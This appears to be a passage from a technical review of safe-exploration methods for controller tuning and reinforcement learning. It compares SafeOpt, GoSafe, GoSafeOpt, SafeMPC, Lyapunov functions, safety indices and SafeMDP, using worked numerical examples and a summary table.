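Being in A now does not guarantee staying in it later. Zhao, He and Liu (2022) point out in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* that some allowed states lead to a violation whatever the controller does. Suppose a cart is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at v metres per second, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². It needs v²/4 metres to stop. With d = 1 and v = 3, the cart has not yet hit the wall, but it will, because it needs 2.25 metres to stop.

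Control engineers therefore look for an *invariant set*, a part of A in which every state has a permitted input that keeps the next state in the same set. For the cart, the states with d ≥ v²/4 form such a set, because full braking always keeps the cart in it. One metre from the wall, the cart can move at most 2 metres per second.

*Recursive feasibility* is the matching property of a controller. If the controller can find a safe input at one time step, it can also find one at the next, for as long as the system runs.

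SafeOpt's requirement g(x) ≥ 0 concerns a setting and a whole trial. It implies neither property.

### One number per trial

To use SafeOpt with a state constraint, an engineer has to turn the recorded states into a single number. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the smallest distance to an obstacle along the trajectory. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, write this more generally as

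g(x) = the smallest value of c(s_k) over the trial

where c(s) ≥ 0 defines the allowed states. If the same setting always produces the same trajectory, g(x) ≥ 0 means that every state in the trial is allowed. An average would not work. A robot that spends nine seconds two metres from an obstacle and one second touching it has an average distance of 1.8 metres, but its smallest distance is zero.

The minimum distance doesn't include when the closest approach happened or what the system was doing at the time. If a recording stops when the cart is one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, the smallest recorded distance is one metre, and the trial looks safe even though the cart is about to crash.

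SafeOpt also cannot stop a trial that is going wrong. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) observe in *GoSafe* that SafeOpt treats a violation as instantaneous, as if nobody could intervene after choosing a setting. On many machines, sensors read the state dozens of times a second and could detect danger before a violation occurs.

Even as a record of the closest approach, the measured minimum is slightly wrong. At 50 readings per second, a robot that approaches an obstacle at one metre per second and turns straight back can come a centimetre closer than any reading shows. Sensor noise has the opposite effect. If a robot stays at a constant distance and its 250 readings have independent normal errors, the lowest reading is on average about 2.8 standard deviations below the true distance. This bias makes the search more cautious, but it violates the assumption that noise averages zero.

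### Safe on average

A setting rarely produces the same trajectory twice. Stenger and colleagues define the score of a setting as its expected value over runs, and treat random starting states and disturbances as noise around that value. Fiedler and colleagues likewise combine disturbances and measurement errors into one noise term. The certified quantity g(x) is then an average over runs, and individual runs can be worse than that average.

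Suppose g(x) = 0.05 and the results of real runs are normally distributed around this value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The setting is safe by SafeOpt's definition, but about 31 per cent of runs break the limit. In 30 runs at such settings, the system would break the limit about nine times, which would not contradict the theorem.

To reduce the violation rate to 1 per cent per run, the engineer must require g(x) ≥ 0.23 instead of g(x) ≥ 0. This is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a violation in a single run. Stenger and colleagues use this form for constrained optimisation. Over 30 runs, a 1 per cent rate still gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one violation. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent requires a margin of about 0.34. The seeds must also meet the chosen margin.

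As with a performance floor, only real variation between runs can break the limit, not sensor noise. Most readings contain both. If the sensor contributes a standard deviation of 0.08 and the system 0.06, the readings still have a total standard deviation of 0.1, but only 20 per cent of runs break the limit.

SafeOpt's formulas use only the total of sensor error and real variation, so the engineer has to separate the two by other means. One way is to record repeated runs at the seed with two sensors whose errors are independent. The covariance between their readings then estimates the variance of the real variation.

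The variation may also change with the setting. If a more aggressive setting doubles the real standard deviation to 0.2, a margin of 0.23 leaves a 12 per cent chance of a violation in each run. Stenger and colleagues cite controller studies that model this changing noise, and note that these models tend to need more data.

### Conditions attached to a certificate

A certificate applies to the conditions of the trials behind it:

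- **Starting state.** A controller that is safe when the drone begins at rest may be unsafe when it is already drifting towards a wall. If the start varies, Sukhija and colleagues suggest treating it as a context, which requires seeds that are safe from every possible start.
- **Reference.** Suppose a drone reaches an angular velocity of 0.4 radians per second on a one-metre move, with a limit of 0.5. If it responds linearly, a two-metre move with the same gains produces 0.8.
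- **Horizon.** An oscillation that starts at 0.01 and grows by 10 per cent per second reaches only 0.016 in a five-second trial. It passes 0.5 after about 41 seconds.
- **Disturbances.** Indoor flights provide no evidence about gusts. The engineer can include a disturbance in every trial, as the test-car team did with its simulated sideways displacement, but the certificate then covers disturbances of that kind only.

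With an invariant set, the guarantee no longer depends on the horizon or on a single starting state. It can also allow for disturbances if the engineer knows a limit on their size.

### When the number is not a smooth function

Taking a minimum over time can create a kink, just as merging several constraints into one does. Suppose a robot arm passes two obstacles, and its clearance at gain x is 0.2 + 0.5x at one and 0.6 − 0.5x at the other. The smaller clearance rises until x = 0.4 and then falls, with a kink at the peak. Because of this kink, the function is outside the RKHS of both the squared exponential kernel and the quadrotor's Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, so no norm bound B is valid, however large.

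The Lipschitz constant is still 0.5, so LoSBO's safety proof is unaffected. In this case the engineer can also avoid the kink by using a separate constraint function for each obstacle. That is harder if the closest approach can occur at any moment of the trial.

Loss of stability is a worse problem. Take again a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a at every time step, starting from 1. Suppose a trial lasts 250 steps and the largest deviation must not exceed 2. For every a up to 1, the largest deviation is the initial one, so trials at these settings all give the same margin of 1 and no warning that a slightly larger a would be unsafe. Above a = 1, the largest deviation is a²⁵⁰, which passes the limit at a = 1.0028 and reaches 12 at a = 1.01.

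The deviation after 50 steps, taken from the same recording, can be much more informative. It is 0.36 for a = 0.98, 0.61 for a = 0.99 and 1 for a = 1, so it rises well before the system becomes unstable. The tracking error in the quadrotor crash did not rise early in this way. Stenger and colleagues caution that keeping a score smooth at the border between successful and crashed trials may require substantial expert knowledge.

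### Switching to a backup during a trial

GoSafe, the algorithm of Baumann and colleagues, uses the live readings that SafeOpt ignores. It models each constraint as a function g(x, s₀) of both the setting and the starting state, and works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until further trials promise little.
2. It explores other starting states from which some setting is certified. This shows which settings can serve as backups, and from where.
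3. It tries settings *outside* the safe set and watches the state. If the state reaches the border of the region with known backups, GoSafe switches to a backup setting. If the trial ends without a switch, the new setting joins the safe set and the search returns to the first stage.

GoSafe can therefore try settings outside SafeOpt's reachable set, even when unsafe settings lie in between, and stop a trial before any harm occurs.

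The guarantee also refers to states. Under the usual assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

c_i(s) ≥ 0 at every moment of every trial, for every constraint i

GoSafe finds the best setting overall only if that setting's trajectory stays within the region for which backups exist. Otherwise the algorithm interrupts every trial of that setting. An interruption doesn't prove that a setting is unsafe, so GoSafe may try it again after learning more backups.

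Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two gains with limits of 90 degrees on the arm and the rod. Before the global search, they ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn backups. Most global trials ended early with a switch to the backup, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The rod never fell. A constrained method that permits violations found similarly good controllers after only 28 and 18 trials, with ten and seven failures respectively.

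These runs used a constant scaling factor, so they do not test the proven bound. The improvement was also small for the number of trials it took. GoSafe seems worthwhile mainly when an engineer has reason to expect a much better region elsewhere.

### Backups from ordinary trials

GoSafe divides the states into a grid, which is impractical in more than about three dimensions. The position and velocity of a robot hand make six dimensions, and a grid with 20 values for each would have 64 million states.

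GoSafeOpt, by Sukhija and colleagues, avoids the grid by reusing the trajectories of safe trials. It relies on the *Markov property*, which means the future depends only on the present state and the controller. If setting x is safe from the usual start, it is also safe from every state the system passes through during the trial. Each safe trial therefore supplies a backup for every state it recorded. At 250 readings per second, a ten-second trial supplies backups for 2,500 states.

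During a trial with an uncertified setting, GoSafeOpt checks the state s at regular intervals. It continues only if it has stored some backup setting x_b, recorded at a state s_b, for which every constraint satisfies

l(x_b) ≥ L_s · (‖s − s_b‖ + Ξ)

Here l(x_b) is the lower bound on the constraint for x_b, L_s limits how fast the constraint value changes with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move between two readings. If no stored backup passes, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest margin l(x_b) − L_s‖s − s_b‖.

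Suppose l(x_b) = 0.3, L_s = 2 and Ξ = 0.05. At a distance of 0.08 from s_b, the right-hand side is 0.26, which is below 0.3, so the trial continues. At the next reading the distance is 0.12 and the right-hand side is 0.34, so GoSafeOpt switches to the backup, which still has a margin of 0.3 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.06. Ξ keeps this margin from being negative, because the state can move at most 0.05 between checks.

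The proof depends on the constraint being a minimum over time. The minimum over the rest of a trajectory is never lower than the minimum over all of it, so l(x_b) is also a valid lower bound from s_b onwards. The proof does not work for accumulated quantities. If a trial may cause at most 10 units of wear, an uncertified setting could cause 8 before the switch and the backup another 6, for a total of 14.

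Sukhija and colleagues first tuned a simulated seven-joint Franka arm, in 20 runs of 200 trials per task. When the arm had to reach a target, the safe settings formed separate regions. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller, while GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best score found by a grid search. On average, 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, so about four in 4,000 were unsafe. All the failures occurred while it was searching within the safe set, as SafeOpt does, so the backup rule did not cause them.

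In a path-following task with four parameters, neither GoSafeOpt nor a swarm version of SafeOpt had an unsafe trial. The constrained method scored about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

In three runs of 50 trials on the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned three stiffness parameters for following a path close to a wall. It switched to a backup when the arm came too close, and no trial broke the limit. The final controller was stiffer along the path than the manufacturer's and followed it more accurately. The swarm version of SafeOpt was also safe but found a worse controller. Sukhija and colleagues chose their constants with a simulator and then adjusted them in cautious trials on the arm, so the results also depend on preparation not included in the trial count.

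Unlike SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt needs live measurements of the whole state, a way to change the controller during a trial, and values for L_s and Ξ. It also needs a system whose behaviour depends only on the measured state. A controller with an internal memory, such as a running sum of past errors, violates this requirement unless the state includes the memory. The main proof also assumes that there are no random disturbances. A gust after the switch could push the arm off the trajectory that made the backup safe.

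Short trials create another gap between theory and practice. In the theory, g(x) is a minimum over all future time, but a state recorded 0.1 seconds before the end of a trial is followed by only 0.1 seconds of data. Leaving the last part of each recording out of the set of backups would be a sensible precaution.

### Learning how the system moves

The alternative to watching for danger is to predict it with a model of the dynamics. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, write the next state as

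s_{k+1} = p(s_k, u_k) + e(s_k, u_k)

where p is a known approximate model, perhaps from physics, and e is its unknown error. They fit a GP to e instead of to a score. Every time step now provides a data point, so a five-second trial at 50 steps per second gives 250.

Their method, SafeMPC, is a form of *predictive control*, which plans several inputs ahead at each time step, applies the first one and plans again. It works roughly as follows:

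1. From the current state, it calculates an ellipsoid that contains the next state if the GP's confidence bounds are valid.
2. It repeats this for each planned input. Every ellipsoid has to cover all the states that could follow from the one before.
3. It accepts a plan only if all the ellipsoids lie inside A and the last lies inside a small invariant set with a known backup controller.
4. It applies the first input and looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it can follow the rest of the old plan and then hand over to the backup.

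Step 4 gives recursive feasibility, since a safe way to continue always exists. With probability at least 1 − δ, all states and inputs stay within their limits at every time step of the operation.

The ellipsoids can grow quickly. Suppose each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by 1.2 and adds 0.1. After one to five steps, the uncertainty in the predicted state is 0.10, 0.22, 0.36, 0.54 and 0.74. If the limit lies 0.5 away from the predicted path, the controller cannot certify a plan longer than three steps, which may be too few to return to the backup's region.

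*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Zeilinger, 2025) describes earlier GP methods as either approximate, and so without guarantees, or overly conservative. Its method draws a finite number of possible dynamics functions from the GP and builds the set of reachable states from their trajectories. The resulting controller is recursively feasible, and safe and stable with high probability. The paper tests the method on two numerical examples, and Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC only on a simulated pendulum.

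Using a learned model still requires choosing constants. SafeMPC needs a norm bound B, now for the model error e. It also needs an initial invariant set, which Koller and colleagues concede is difficult to find for general systems.

### Lyapunov functions and safety indices

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a kind of energy to each state. If every step of the controller lowers V from states where V is at or near some level, and never raises V above that level from lower states, then the states below the level form an invariant set. Koller and colleagues mention earlier work that guarantees safety by optimising controllers under such stability constraints.

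Suppose s_{k+1} equals 0.8 s_k plus an unknown error of at most 0.1 in size, and let V = |s|. If |s| is at most 1, the next state is at most 0.9 in size, so a system that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range. If the error could be as large as 0.3, the bound on the next state would be 1.1 and the certificate would fail. More data about the dynamics can therefore certify a range of states by reducing the bound on the error, even if the controller stays the same.

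The *safety index* of Zhao and colleagues corrects individual inputs. In its simplest form, it is

φ = d_min − d − k · ḋ

where d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min the smallest permitted distance, ḋ the rate at which the distance grows, and k a positive constant. With d_min = 0.5 and k = 1, a robot two metres away that approaches at 1 metre per second has φ = −0.5. At 2 metres per second φ is +0.5, and the robot has to slow down although it is still far from the obstacle.

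A learning system proposes an input, and the safeguard replaces it with the closest input that keeps φ at or below zero or, if φ is already positive, lowers it by a fixed amount. The safeguard predicts φ with a GP model of the dynamics and adds a margin for the model's uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues prove that a suitable input always exists if the robot can increase ḋ from every state, the transition data cover a fine enough grid of states, and k is large enough.

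In simulated control tasks, the method had almost no violations. The theory assumes noise-free observations of deterministic dynamics, and covering a grid of states takes a lot of data when there are many dimensions. The data also has to be collected safely, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on the real machine.

### Exploring one move at a time

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, whatever it tried before. Sui and colleagues chose problems in which decisions do not change the system's state, because this allows simpler algorithms with stronger guarantees. A rover on unknown terrain, by contrast, has to drive to the next place, and the drive itself must be safe.

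Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this case. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, such as the cells of a map, and actions that lead from one state to another. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, fits a GP to an unknown safety value for each state and enters a state only if it meets three conditions:

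- The lower bound at a known state, minus the usual Lipschitz allowance, certifies the new state as safe.
- An action leads to it from a state that already meets all three conditions.
- A path through certified states leads back.

SafeMDP will not send the rover onto a flat crater floor if the rover can drive down the slope but not back up, even if the floor itself is safe. If the only way back leads through another cell, SafeMDP has to certify that cell before the rover enters the crater. Like recursive feasibility, the third condition ensures that the rover never runs out of safe actions.

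Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP visits no unsafe state, never gets stuck, and explores, to a chosen accuracy, everything it can safely reach. They demonstrate it on digital terrain maps. Unlike SafeMPC, it needs no backup controller, but where each action leads must be deterministic and known in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a slow rover that moves from cell to cell, but much less so for a drone in flight.

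If safety changes over time, even a safe return path may become unsafe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) therefore uses a GP over space and time and a more conservative safe set, so that the agent does not enter states where it might later have no safe action.

### The case for certifying settings

State-level guarantees cover more but require much more knowledge. The dynamics of a drone with 12 state variables and four inputs depend on 16 quantities, while the quadrotor search had to learn a function of two gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that model-based methods need a model and a description of its uncertainty in advance, and that both must be accurate enough to guarantee stability. They had no such model of the quadrotor's on-board controller.

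Certifying settings avoids these requirements. Stenger and colleagues note that the engineer does not need to know the control law, only how to change some of its parameters and observe the effect. The controller can have an internal memory, and the system can include cameras, filters and planning software too complex to describe in a few equations. If each run starts from nearly the same state, follows the same reference and varies little, the practical difference between the two kinds of guarantee may be small.

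Engineers can also combine these methods. If a rough model shows that some settings are unstable, the search can exclude them from the start. The search can also tune the objective weights of a predictive controller that enforces the state constraints itself. A bad choice of weights then reduces performance, while safety depends on the controller's assumptions.

The table compares the methods, assuming that all their constants are correct.

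| Method | Object certified | Knowledge needed | Time covered | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | a setting | a safe seed, and B and L for functions of the setting | one trial of fixed length from a fixed start, on average over runs | none |
| GoSafe | a setting paired with a starting state | as SafeOpt, plus live state readings, deterministic dynamics and a limit on change across states | every moment of every trial | switches to a backup setting |
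| GoSafeOpt | a setting, with backups for the states it passes through | as GoSafe, plus the farthest move between readings | every moment of every trial | switches to a backup setting |
| SafeMPC | a plan that ends in an invariant set | an approximate model, a norm bound on its error, and a backup controller | every time step of operation | plans again at every step |
| Lyapunov function | a set of states that the system cannot leave | a model with error bounds, and a suitable energy function | as long as the system runs | none beyond the controller itself |
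| Safety index | an input in the current state | transition data over a grid of states, and enough braking power everywhere | every time step of operation | replaces unsafe inputs |
| SafeMDP | a state with a safe way back | where every action leads, and L for the safety value | every move | allows only certified moves |
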